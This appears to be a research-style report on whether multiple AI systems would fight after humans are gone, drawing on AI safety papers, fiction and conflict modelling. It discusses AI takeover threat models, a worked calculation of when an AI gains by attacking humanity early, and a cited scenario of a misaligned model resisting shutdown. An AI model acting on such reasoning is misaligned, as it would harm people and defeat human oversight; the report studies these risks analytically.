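# Would AI systems fight one another after humans are gone, and would the fights be ones that humans started?

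## What the question asks and what counts as a fight

Research on conflict between AI systems is part of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It takes much of its theory from economics and from studies of why states go to war, and it usually assumes that people are still around, either to be harmed by a conflict or to step in and settle it. The question here is about a more extreme case, in which humans are extinct or permanently out of power and more than one AI system is still running, with goals that do not fully agree. Would those systems fight, and if so, would they be continuing quarrels that began between the states and companies that built them?

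Nobody can observe a world after humans are gone. The evidence consists of arguments about how capable agents deal with rivals, a few written scenarios, and experiments with present AI agents, which may be a poor guide to systems able to outlast their makers. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) gives one reason to ask the question even though no humans would be left. Developers might fail to give artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work, the goals they intended, and a catastrophe that humans cannot reverse might follow. Making AGI systems less prone to conflict beforehand might still be worth the effort, because it could lower the chance of outcomes worse than extinction.

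### How humans could be gone

Human institutions can currently restrain conflict between AI systems. Courts can hear disputes and enforce rulings, operators can switch systems off, and owners can give, change or withdraw orders. A human-absent world is one in which humans are extinct or can no longer affect what AI systems do. How much remains of these institutions depends on how humans died out or lost their influence.

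After human extinction, data centres and power stations may keep running for a while, and AI systems may keep following orders that nobody can withdraw. An AI instructed to defend a border would have no one to tell it that the war was over. The cause of the extinction also matters, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could leave behind systems that still faithfully follow human orders, whereas an AI that killed everyone was presumably not following them to begin with.

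Permanent loss of power is harder to see than extinction. People are alive, judges may still sit and owners may still issue instructions, but none of it has any effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, imagine a city whose laws give mice all the big decisions and most of the property. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that the city's human residents would end up with almost all the real power anyway. Humans could likewise lose power to AI without any change in the law. AI systems might then quarrel over the remaining people, with one trying to protect them while another wants the land they live on, which could not happen if humans were extinct.

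The third possibility is a deliberate handover of authority from people to AI systems. Owners and operators step down, but they first have time to cancel orders that contradict one another, write rules for disputes, and perhaps set up courts in which machines are both judges and litigants. A handover produces a human-absent world only if people cannot reverse it, because the power to reverse it amounts to an off switch. Few writers argue for an irreversible handover. Matthew Barnett (2025) makes a more limited case in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, arguing that legal autonomy for AIs has moral value beyond its practical benefit to humans. He also observes that discussions of AI risk often take for granted that the main goal is to prevent human disempowerment.

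Two AI systems that can take a dispute to a working court are in a very different position from two systems with no authority above them, so a prediction about one pair may be wrong about the other.

### Whose quarrel it would be

The Cooperative AI Foundation's survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "principal" for the person, group or other body (such as a company or government) on whose behalf an AI acts. A rivalry between two AI systems is inherited when it exists because their principals were rivals.

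Whether AI systems would fight and whether they would be fighting over something humans started are separate questions. Suppose a company built two systems for unrelated jobs, one to run chip factories and one to design spacecraft. After the company is gone, both need the output of the same power station, and one disables the other to get it. The two systems have fought, but not over a human quarrel. Now suppose two hostile states each leave behind a military AI with orders to hold the same strait, and the orders remain in force after both governments are gone. The systems compare their forces, conclude that the losses from a battle would outweigh the value of the strait, and agree to share it, so the quarrel that humans started continues after them without leading to a fight.

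Whether humans started a fight between AI systems is best judged by whether the systems would still have fought if their principals had been on good terms. The factory and spacecraft systems would have, so humans did not start those fights by this test. If the systems at the strait had fought, humans probably would have started that fight. In a looser sense, humans would have started any fight between machines they built, but that reading makes the second question trivial.

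The test gives different results for systems that do what their makers intended and systems that do not. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario about three closely matched American companies, the leading company's most capable model turns out to be misaligned and resists being shut down. Such a system may have no interest in its developer's enemies, but its own goals can conflict with those of other systems. An AI aligned with its principal can inherit the principal's enemies along with the principal's instructions. As Hammond and colleagues point out, aligning each AI with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. If humans started a war, good alignment may even be the reason the machines continue it.

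### How to count AI systems

A fight needs at least two parties, but it is not obvious how to count AI systems, because a developer can train a model once and run millions of copies of it. As a working definition, Yudkowsky and Soares treat thinking machinery of any size as a single AI if its parts do not become serious rivals as the whole expands. Copies that all work toward the same end are therefore parts of one AI. They concede that the matter is probably more about words than substance, since AIs lack the clear boundaries of evolved organisms. Under this definition, the number of copies and where they run do not matter. Even two copies of the same program on the same machine are separate AI systems if they pursue different ends and may compete.

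The phrase "the same end" is ambiguous, and Hammond and colleagues draw a distinction that clarifies it. Two players who care only whether their team wins have identical objectives, but two players who each want a prize that only one of them can have are in symmetric positions with conflicting objectives. The same distinction applies to copies of an AI. If their goal is for as many bridges as possible to exist, they have no reason to mind which copy builds them. If each copy's goal is to keep itself running, the goals are worded identically, but the copies are potential rivals for hardware.

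The count can also change without anyone building anything. Copies that began as one AI may drift apart in their goals until they compete, at which point they are two. Separate systems may merge. And the count may be one from the start. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, a speculative essay from January 2026, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026)

 calls that outcome monotheism: one ultimate AI controls everything. Its polytheism is a world in which several AIs persist in some more or less stable balance. Under monotheism there is nobody to fight, and the hypothetical is over before it starts. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that one AI would dominate its competitors, but they describe the matter as a hard call.

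### Competition, costly conflict and elimination

Two AI systems compete when they pursue goals that cannot both be fully met. For example, they may bid against each other for electricity or race to reach the same asteroid. Competition need not involve damage, and if it counted as fighting, the answer to the main question would trivially be yes.

A conflict is costly when it leaves every party worse off than some agreement they could have reached. Suppose that two systems contest 100 units of computing capacity, and that each values capacity in proportion to the amount. A war would destroy 20 units and give each side an even chance of holding the remaining 80, so each can expect 40. An equal split would give each of them 50. Even after the war, when the winner has 80 units and the loser has none, both would have been better off with a 90 to 10 split in the winner's favor. There is a large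 literature on why capable agents might fight anyway.

This definition counts costs by the AI systems' own goals, whereas Clifton and colleagues mostly use "conflict" for what is costly by human standards. They expect the two kinds of cost to coincide usually, since a war that destroys resources is normally bad for anyone who had a use for them, but they note that this isn't logically necessary.

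Elimination means destroying, disabling or forcibly taking over a rival system. It can come at the end of a war that harms both sides, but it need not harm the attacker. If one of the two systems can rewrite the other overnight, without loss or risk, and take all 100 units, no division could give it more. The victim has lost everything, but there is no agreement that both would have preferred, so by the definition above no costly conflict has occurred. Anyone who asks whether the machines would fight surely wants to know about this case, which an argument that clever agents avoid waste does not cover.

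Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. They call failure among agents with the same objective miscoordination. In one of their experiments, a language model trained on American driving conventions and another trained on Indian ones had to make way for an emergency vehicle. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. A similar failure between parts of one AI could do great damage, but the parts would not be in conflict, because they would have the same objective.

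In their scheme, conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but are not completely opposed. Formally, it is any outcome in such a setting that lies off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no agent can gain unless another loses. This definition includes the war over computing capacity but not the overnight takeover. It also includes things that are not fights, such as lawsuits and the exhaustion of a shared fishery. In this report, a fight means that at least one system damages, disables or seizes another, whether with missiles or by breaking into its software.

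Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, typically in secret and at someone else's expense, as when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high. Much of the worry about it is that AIs could collude against their human overseers. That worry no longer applies once humans are gone, although two systems could still collude against a third.

The conflict class excludes cases where the two sides' objectives are completely opposed, because one side's gain is then always the other's loss and no bargain can help both. Much of the disagreement about AI wars is about whether rival systems would be in that position or could both gain from a deal.

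### What people have predicted

Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable AIs to be good at reaching agreements with one another. Such systems might inspect each other's minds for honesty, merge, or jointly build a successor that both trust. Clifton and colleagues doubt that capability alone is enough to prevent conflict. They argue that making credible promises and disclosing private information would remove some causes of conflict but not others, such as a preference for conflict itself. Hammond and colleagues make a related point by comparing such systems to adults, who may be able to stop children from fighting and still have conflicts of their own.

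Some people in online debates about AI risk make a much grimmer prediction. In their view, each AI with an unbounded goal is a mortal threat to every other, alliances between them are temporary, and they keep fighting until the AIs pursuing one goal have won.

Others look to trade and property to prevent conflict. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argued that AIs with legal freedoms could pursue their goals openly within a legal framework, which would benefit both humans and AIs. In AXRP's podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argued that AIs that had come to rely on a system of property would not kill humans or steal from them, for fear of undermining that system. Both arguments are about dealings between AIs and people. Applied to a world without people, they suggest that AIs would have similar reasons not to rob each other. Foresight Institute's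 *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a book chapter, proposes a world of many AIs that cooperate voluntarily and hold one another in check. This arrangement can break down if a single entity grows so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that property norms would protect humans. They argue that an AI could take human property without alarming other AIs, much as a man who collects eggs from his hens does not strike his neighbours as a thief. But that dispute is about whether the norms would cover humans. Pessimists about human survival and believers in trade are closer on how AIs would treat each other than their dispute suggests. Their main opponents on that question are those who doubt that AIs could make any arrangement hold.

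## How many separate systems would be left

If only one AI system remained after humans were gone, it would have no other AI to fight. How many would remain depends partly on how humans disappear. After a pandemic or a nuclear war, any system that could keep its own power and cooling running without people could survive, whether or not it had an advantage over the others. If an AI took power from humans, the number left would depend on whether its rivals could withstand it. People could also determine the number beforehand. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay, notes that most scenarios in which AGI arrives within a few years lean toward a single dominant system, either because a government nationalises the AI companies or works closely with them, or because one AI escapes control.

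### The size of the leader's advantage

The usual argument that only one system would be left starts from self-improvement. An AI that can do AI research improves its own design, the improved version does further research faster, and a small lead grows into a large one. The leader can then sabotage its rivals while they are still weak, for example by corrupting a training run or breaking into another developer's network. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and he argues that an AI with a decisive advantage would have fewer reasons than a human organisation to hold back from creating one.

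In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) accepts much of Bostrom's reasoning. Large human organisations leak secrets and lose effort to members who serve their own interests. An AI whose parts all share its goals could grow without either problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a slight lead could put one AI far ahead of the rest. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, from the online supplement to their book, compares two nuclear chain reactions, in which each neutron produces an average of 0.98 or 1.02 new ones. After 100 generations, a thousand neutrons would become about 130 in the first reaction and about 7,200 in the second. Their best guess is that a similar threshold lies somewhere between present AIs and AIs that can develop their own technologies, and that the first system to cross it would leave its near equals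 far behind. They point out that the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the chatbot ChatGPT were each more or less alone in their class when they appeared. But competitors later caught up with ChatGPT, which had no means of stopping them. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that there may be no such threshold and that companies may improve their AIs at the same pace. They think it would hardly matter to humans whether one AI or a group of AIs pushed them aside, but the number of AIs would strongly affect whether a fight could follow.

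Wu doubts that a lead turns into control so easily. A leader cannot disable competitors it does not know about. Competitors may also make their own discoveries, and they need only enough strength to resist, which usually takes less time to build than the strength to dominate. Wu's main historical example is nuclear weapons. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in 1945 but did not gain control of the world. The United States may have held back for reasons that would not stop an AI, which weakens the example. Wu has already accepted that such reasons would restrain AIs less.

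Wu also expects physical limits to slow the leader. By Wu's estimate, the 2016 version of AlphaGo drew more than 164,000 watts, compared with about 20 for a human brain, and AI hardware still needs people to maintain it. But these limits would also slow the pursuers, and any AI that outlasts humans must no longer need human maintenance.

Wu shows that each step toward a singleton could fail, so several systems could remain, but this doesn't establish how likely that outcome is. In the dissertation, Wu counts a world as one of multi-AI competition only if no system can destroy or control another. This excludes two AIs that could destroy each other but have so far refrained, even though they are the pair most in danger of a war.

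### How close the leading systems are

The leading AI systems are now close in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports from Epoch's data that the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median leader stayed in first place for about seven weeks.

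In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on one index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166 points (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). All three companies then released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index that month, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

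Some developers that trail these companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can run and retrain such a model, and the developer cannot take it back. Thieves could do the same with an unpublished model if they copied its weights. Developers near the top of the field still publish weights. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot and Mistral released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 in November 2026.

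Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, or about eight points on its index. The lag was slightly wider than in October 2025, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lag is six to seven months in cybersecurity, probably the skill that matters most for attacking another AI, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and Epoch AI has never measured a gap of less than four months.

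These figures compare models that outsiders can test. A company may have a much stronger unreleased model, and a developer can make a model look closer to the leader than it is by tuning it for public tests. Still, if humans lost power to systems as evenly matched as these, there would probably be more than one contender.

A lag of four months could still decide the outcome if progress became much faster. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or roughly five points every four months. If the leader began to improve ten times as fast and its pursuer did the same four months later, the leader would gain about 50 points in between. That is more than the roughly 40 points that separate the original GPT-4 from Gemini 4 Argon. Nobody knows what such scores would mean in practice, but a lag that stays the same in months can become a much larger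 difference in ability.

Bostrom gives an example in which one project leads another by six months. Each project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leading project finishes in month 12. The other starts in month 6 and reaches the crossover point in month 15, three months after the leader has reached strong superintelligence.

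### Attack time, defence time and lag

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that only one powerful AI would remain, given that at least one exists, and call this the polarity problem. In a draft paper they model it as a race between the leader's attack and the second system's defence. Each AI first goes through a takeoff, at the end of which it is acting on its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. The leader's attack is ready after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second AI starts later, so its defence is ready after the lag plus its takeoff time plus its defence time. Takeoff is equally long for both and cancels out. One system is therefore left if

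attack time < lag + defence time.

If an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the defending system is 51 days behind, the attack succeeds one day before the defence is ready. If scarce resources make both take half as long again, the attack takes 150 days, the defence is ready after 126, and both systems survive. An attack that takes less time than the lag succeeds however quickly the other side can defend itself, so a system four months behind would lose to a rival that could attack within weeks. If two systems were level, the outcome would depend on whether attack or defence was faster. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite cybersecurity research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, and that defenders may gain it when they have the resources to find and repair most of their weak points.

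In one example, the expected lag is months and the expected times for an attack and a defence are days, which gives a probability of at least 0.92 that a single system remains. That figure follows from the assumptions about timing and is not evidence for them. With averages of 30 units of time for an attack, 15 for the lag and 3 for a defence, the probability falls to about 0.003. The model is useful mainly for identifying which quantities matter, and nobody has measured those quantities for systems of this kind.

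It also leads to a disagreement with Bostrom, who thinks that a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up favours the leader. In the model, the shape of the takeoff makes no difference, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a finished defence always works and an unfinished one always fails. But an AI that completed its defences in March might well fall in June to an attacker that had since become far more capable. They acknowledge that the chance of winning could depend on relative strength, and leave that version for later work.

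The simplest model also assumes that the leader always attacks, that there are only two AIs, that both know which is ahead, and that they cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. These assumptions favour a single survivor. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax all of them except the one about bargaining. An AI that can choose whether to attack has less reason to do so if a failed attack would leave it much worse off. If it does not know whether it is ahead, it has more reason to strengthen its defences, since a rival may already be preparing to attack.

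Extra rivals also make total victory harder. An attacker with a 90% chance of defeating each of five rivals would defeat all five only about 59% of the time if the results were independent. The results would not be independent if all five ran the same model, because a single flaw might let the attacker into every one of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect a more varied population of AIs to be harder for one attacker to conquer.

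### Whether the fight would come first

Some people think every AI with an unbounded goal is a mortal threat to every other. They also expect the fighting to start before any AI is able to remove humanity. If they are right, the main fight would be over by the time humans were gone, and possibly only one AI would be left.

The argument assumes that only one goal can win in the end and that taking over the world takes a long time. Waiting would make an AI stronger, but companies would keep building new AIs in the meantime, and its own developer might replace it with a version that has slightly different goals. The AI's chance of winning in the end is roughly its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of equally strong AIs, itself included, that would compete for control.

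Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of defeating humanity today and is one of five such contenders, which gives it a 0.4% chance of ending up in control. If its chance of defeating humanity doubles every year, it reaches 8% after two years. If there are ten contenders by then, its chance of ending up in control is 0.8%, so it does better by waiting. If there are 40, that chance is only 0.2%, so it does better by attacking at once, despite the poor odds. If contenders multiply quickly, people would therefore see a series of failed attacks. They might also see AIs informing on one another, sabotaging new versions, or joining with humans to bring down whichever AI was closest to success. Humans might survive all of this, in which case the question of what AIs do after humans are gone would not arise.

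The most direct reply is that the AIs have a common enemy in humans. Several of them could pool what they know, punish any that refused to join, and put off their own quarrels until humans were out of the way. The world without humans would then begin with several powerful systems whose alliance had just lost its purpose. Those who expect an early fight answer that partners who plan to kill each other will not stay partners for long. If two allied AIs would each have a 50% chance of final control if both waited, and one could raise its chance to 51% by striking first, it would strike. But with an advantage that small, even a slight risk of retaliation or of discovery by humans would make it wait, so the prediction of early betrayal depends on a first strike giving a much larger advantage.

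Others reject the premise that only one goal can win. An AI that wants red paperclips and an AI that wants blue ones could avoid war by agreeing to make both in proportion to their strength, say 70% red and 30% blue. Sceptics reply that two superpowers cannot guarantee peace just by signing a contract, and that each AI would keep looking for a way to take the other's share.

The claim that takeover is hard also fits poorly with the claim that the first AI to attack would win. An attack strong enough to defeat every other AI would probably be strong enough to prevent new ones, which would mean that takeover was not so hard. If no AI can manage such an attack, striking first does not win the war. A long war before humans lose power requires AIs that can badly damage one another but cannot defeat one another. And if one AI became overwhelmingly powerful within months, later rivals would have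 little time to affect the outcome.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would probably be safer among several AIs than under one, because some of the AIs might side with humans and because humans could be useful members of a coalition. If so, the fact that humans are gone makes it more likely that a single AI is left. Suppose that one dominant AI and several AIs were equally likely at the outset, and that humans lost power in 90% of the cases with one and 45% of the cases with several. Two thirds of human-absent worlds would then have a single AI. The shift would be smaller, or would reverse, if wars between AIs often killed the humans caught between them, a danger that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise.

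### Whether copies of one model are on one side

Even if a single model had won, its copies could be on different sides. They count as one system only if their goals are about the world, such as having as many bridges as possible, and not about themselves, such as staying switched on. A goal of completing "my task" also divides copies, because each has a different task. If two such copies run factories that draw steel from the same warehouse, any steel one takes is unavailable to the other.

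Copies that share a goal about the world may still get in each other's way, because they have seen different things and hold different beliefs. They can resolve this by sharing information, since none of them gains from misleading the others. Copies with goals about themselves do have a reason to mislead each other, for example by lying about how much steel they need.

Wu assumes that the parts of one AI have identical interests and will never betray it. That holds for copies whose goals are about the world rather than their own survival. But Wu also expects, following the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that repeated selection could strengthen an AI's goal of not being switched off. If each copy acquired that goal for itself, the copies' interests would differ and they could betray the AI. Those conflicting interests would make a single large AI less efficient and less secretive than Wu assumes,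 as they do in a human organisation.

Retraining a model may also change its goals slightly, leaving old and new versions with different goals but most of the same abilities. If a model's weights are published, thousands of owners can give it different instructions or retrain it for different ends. The number of sides could therefore differ from the number of models. Copies of one model could become thousands of rivals, and two models from hostile companies would count as one system if the only goal of each was for the same forests to keep growing.

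## Which human rivalries could outlast the humans

Several AI systems might outlast humans, and some might have served states that were hostile to each other. Their makers' hostility would matter only if it carried over to the machines. Two well-known works of fiction dealt with this question long before anyone could build such systems.

Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word "robot". In Project Gutenberg's English text, a single factory makes artificial workers called Robots, and governments buy them as soldiers. The factory's manager, Harry Domin, wrongly believes that people have put down a Robot uprising. He announces that every country will have its own factory, making "National Robots" of different colours and languages. To keep humanity safe, he wants people to encourage misunderstandings until each Robot hates every Robot with another factory's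 mark.

Domin never gets the chance, because an international organisation of Robots has already ordered Robots everywhere to kill all humans and then go back to work. In the epilogue, one man is left alive and a Central Committee governs the Robots, who have mined a billion tons of coal in a year. Although they were once soldiers for rival governments, they show no sign of fighting one another.

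In D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, the United States and the Soviet Union separately build defence computers. Kirkus Reviews quotes the American president announcing that the nation's defence is now "the responsibility of a machine". That machine, Colossus, can respond automatically to a nuclear attack. According to EBSCO's summary, the Soviet Union soon announces a similar computer called Guardian. The two computers ask to be connected and soon exchange scientific theories too quickly for people to follow. When the governments cut the link, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. Both refuse to shoot the missiles down until the governments restore the connection. The computers then take control of the world together.

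In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, Domin assumes that machines do not come to hate each other merely because their owners do, and that someone has to teach them to. The play is fiction, so it is not evidence of what real systems would do. Hostility could pass from people to AI systems through the systems' goals and orders, the attitudes they learned in training, or the weapons and territory they hold. It could also survive as distrust after years of spying, or in threats and promises that an AI made for somebody who has since died.

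### Goals and standing orders

An AI may have a goal or an order that names an enemy. Whether the conflict continues after the people who gave the order are dead can depend on how the order is worded. An AI told to protect State A's citizens from State B has no one left to protect once the last citizen is dead. But if the order is to keep State B's forces out of a strait, the AI still has a task as long as State B's warships can sail without crews.

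The order must also remain in force without anyone to renew it. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974, 29 years after the Second World War ended, and surrendered only when his former commander came to cancel his orders. With humans gone, no commander could do this, but the order would still end if it had an expiry date, if its target disappeared, or if people had cancelled it before handing over power.

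The rivalry might also end because the AI considered the purpose of its orders. A government that ordered an AI to hold a strait probably wanted to protect its trade, which would have ended when the humans died. An AI that follows the purpose of its orders would then have a reason to leave, while one that follows their exact words would stay. Two AIs that stayed could fight without ill will because their instructions were incompatible. Experimenters have begun to create this situation with present AI agents.

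### Attitudes learned from people

Language models learn from human writing, which includes propaganda, war memoirs and national histories. Radius, the leader of Čapek's Robots, has a similar education, because he worked in a library so that he could read everything. When the last man asks why the Robots killed everyone, Radius answers that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be like human beings, and tells him to read history.

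Developers then adjust what a model has learned by choosing which answers to reward, and national laws may influence their choices. A government could use the same method to carry out Domin's plan, by rewarding a model for treating another country's systems as enemies.

An attitude acquired in this way is stored in the model's weights, so the death of its developers would not remove it. Retraining could remove it, and so might long experience with systems that do not behave as the old texts suggest. The attitude would also need a target, and dislike of a country's people would have none once those people were dead, unless the AI extended it to the machines they built.

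In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven AI models for national bias, using 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. All seven models showed some bias about particular countries. They often recommended less escalation and intervention when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or the United Kingdom.

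Only one of the seven models came from a Chinese company and none from a Russian one, so the pattern does not look like loyalty to the developer's country. It is also unclear which country the bias favours, if any. A model trained on many accounts of American interventions might recommend more of them to the United States without preferring any country's success.

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested models on neutral descriptions of historical events, paired with conflicting accounts from the viewpoints of the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China. The models favoured some national accounts over others, and instructing them to avoid bias had little effect. The Soviet Union had dissolved more than thirty years earlier, so a model can learn to favour or disfavour a state that no longer exists.

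In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for something closer to a goal. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the answers to calculate how much each model valued each outcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. OpenAI, which made GPT-4o, is an American company, so this is a poor example of inherited patriotism too. The method also forces a choice, so a slight tendency to pick one answer can look like a preference.

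All three experiments recorded answers to short questions, mostly from models that newer ones have since replaced. None showed a model working toward a country's victory. A model with that goal would pursue it when nobody had raised the subject, give up other things to advance it, and try new methods when the old ones failed. A model may prefer China's account of a border war without ever acting on the dispute.

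A weak bias could still matter if an AI had to make a close decision. Suppose a system cannot tell whether a failure in its power grid was an accident or an attack. If it had learned from human texts to suspect one country's machines more than another's, that suspicion might determine its response, even if it had no national goal.

### Weapons, territory and automatic retaliation

An AI can inherit the weapons from a human rivalry without caring about the rivalry itself. Suppose two states no longer exist, but each has left an AI in control of missiles aimed at the other's data centres. Each AI has a reason to fear the other's missiles, even if neither cares about the border the missiles once defended.

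The danger lasts only as long as the weapons work and someone or something can fire them. Many nuclear warheads use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, half of which decays about every twelve years. An AI would have to replace the tritium, or its arsenal would gradually become unreliable. The two AIs could also dismantle their missiles or aim them elsewhere, if each could be sure that the other had done the same.

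Rivalries over territory last longer, since mines, dams and factories stay where people built them. Two AIs that each control what their states controlled would meet along the old border. They could fight over a shared river or power line, but the border could also help them avoid a fight, because both would already know where it runs.

The Soviet Union built a retaliation system that could work after its leaders were dead. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985, and Russia still has it. By most accounts the system is normally off, and a senior official would have to switch it on during a crisis. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop it, said it would then use seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them, it would check whether communication links to the General Staff, the military high command,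 still worked.

If the links worked and no further signs of attack appeared for a time, probably fifteen minutes to an hour, the system would shut down, on the assumption that officials were still alive to order a response. If the links were dead, it would give the people on duty in a protected bunker the authority to launch. Command rockets would then fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles.

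Accounts differ on whether Perimeter needed those people. A former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces said in 1992 that the system could launch every missile automatically. Other officials said the leadership had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it. More recent accounts generally describe a semi-automatic system in which duty officers would make the final decision.

If the recent accounts are right, Perimeter could detect an attack and a loss of contact with the high command without human help, but it could not start a war on its own. Someone had to switch it on beforehand, and someone had to be alive in the bunker at the end. A pandemic that killed everyone would not set it off, because the sensors would detect no explosions. Even a fully automatic version could add only one last attack to a human war. It could not build new missiles, negotiate with the other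 side, or detect that the enemy's population was already dead.

An AI in charge of the missiles would not have these limits. It could keep the weapons in repair for decades and choose new targets. Unlike a set of sensors, it could also recognize that nobody was left to protect or avenge. Replacing the duty officers with an AI would therefore not necessarily make a posthumous war more likely.

### Distrust, threats and promises

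States spy on each other's computer systems, and the software they plant may keep running after the spies are dead. The online essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* describes how one country's AGI could hide in another's radar or military communications long before anyone used it. The victim could not know how secure its defences were. An agreement not to attack would also be hard to enforce, because neither side could detect a violation.

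The essay is about human governments, and it concludes that aligned AGI would not make war much more likely, partly because AI may come to help defenders more than attackers. But the hidden software would remain a problem for whichever systems took over from those governments. Suppose that State A's AI finds twelve hostile programs in its power stations. It does not know whether there are more, so it may suspect an attack whenever a turbine fails. The essay describes a war of many small acts of sabotage, each too minor to detect. Two AIs could fight such a war for a long time, or wrongly believe that they were fighting one.

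This distrust would last only if the hidden access still worked and the rival could use it. State B's AI could hand over a full list of the programs, but State A's AI would need a way to check that it was complete. State A's AI could instead replace the affected equipment. If State B's AI had played no part in the spying, State A's AI would also learn little about how it behaves from the old intrusions, because they were the work of officials who are now dead.

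An AI may also have made threats for its principal. Suppose an AI acting for State A's government warned State B that it would destroy State B's satellites if State B sank any of State A's ships. The purpose was to protect the ships. If one is sunk after everyone in State A has died, carrying out the threat no longer helps anyone it was meant to protect.

The AI might carry out the threat anyway if it could not cancel it. It might also do so to keep other systems believing its own threats. Or it might have changed its own goals earlier to make State B believe the warning. Carrying out the threat would then be one of the AI's goals, and would remain one after the government was gone. This kind of commitment also gives each side a reason to commit first.

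Promises can last in the same ways, and some would keep the peace. If the two states had signed an armistice, their AIs might continue to observe it. A promise to defend an ally could instead bring a third system into a fight. Normally, the recipient of a promise can release the party that made it. If the recipient is dead, nobody can do so unless both AIs accept that the right has passed to the AI that served the recipient.

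### Two AIs whose states are dead

Suppose a disease has killed everyone in two hostile states. Each state leaves behind an AI that runs its power stations, factories and armed drones. Each AI controls five of the two states' ten provinces. What State A's AI does next depends on the goal it was pursuing.

If the AI's goal is for State A to prevail, its next move depends on what "State A" means once the humans are gone. If it means the people of State A, the goal has already failed, and defeating State B's AI would not change that. If it means the government's control of land, the AI may regard itself as what remains of the government, and State B's AI may have the same goal for its own state. If each AI's only goal is to hold more provinces than the other, splitting the ten provinces evenly satisfies neither goal, and a six-to-four split satisfies only one. A war that wrecked factories in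 all ten would destroy nothing that mattered to either AI. The human quarrel could therefore continue, because no division of the land would be acceptable to both.

Peace is more likely if the goal changes slightly, so that each AI wants as many working provinces as possible under its own state's control. Both then lose when a war wrecks factories, so they have a reason to bargain and may prefer not to fight, even if they stay loyal to their states and the dispute continues.

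If the AI's goal is to obey State A's leaders, it can receive no new orders from them and might stop acting. It might instead search for someone with authority over it, as Čapek's Robots send out expeditions to find surviving humans. Or it might treat the leaders' last order as still binding, in which case the quarrel could continue. An obedient AI is also easy to deceive. If State B's AI had obtained the dead president's codes, it could order its rival to ground every drone.

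If State A's AI is trying to gain resources, it would take a power station from State B or from State A's closest ally, whichever was easier. A fight with State B's AI would then be a new quarrel, because it would have happened even if the two states had been friends. The old rivalry might still affect which system State A's AI fought first. If State A had put its drones along the border with State B, for example, State B's power stations near the border would be the easiest to seize.

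Two AIs can end up in a fight that humans started even if only one of them has a goal tied to the human rivalry. If State A's AI aims to make State A prevail and State B's AI aims only to acquire resources, State B's AI must still defend itself when State A's drones attack.

### How long a loyalty could last

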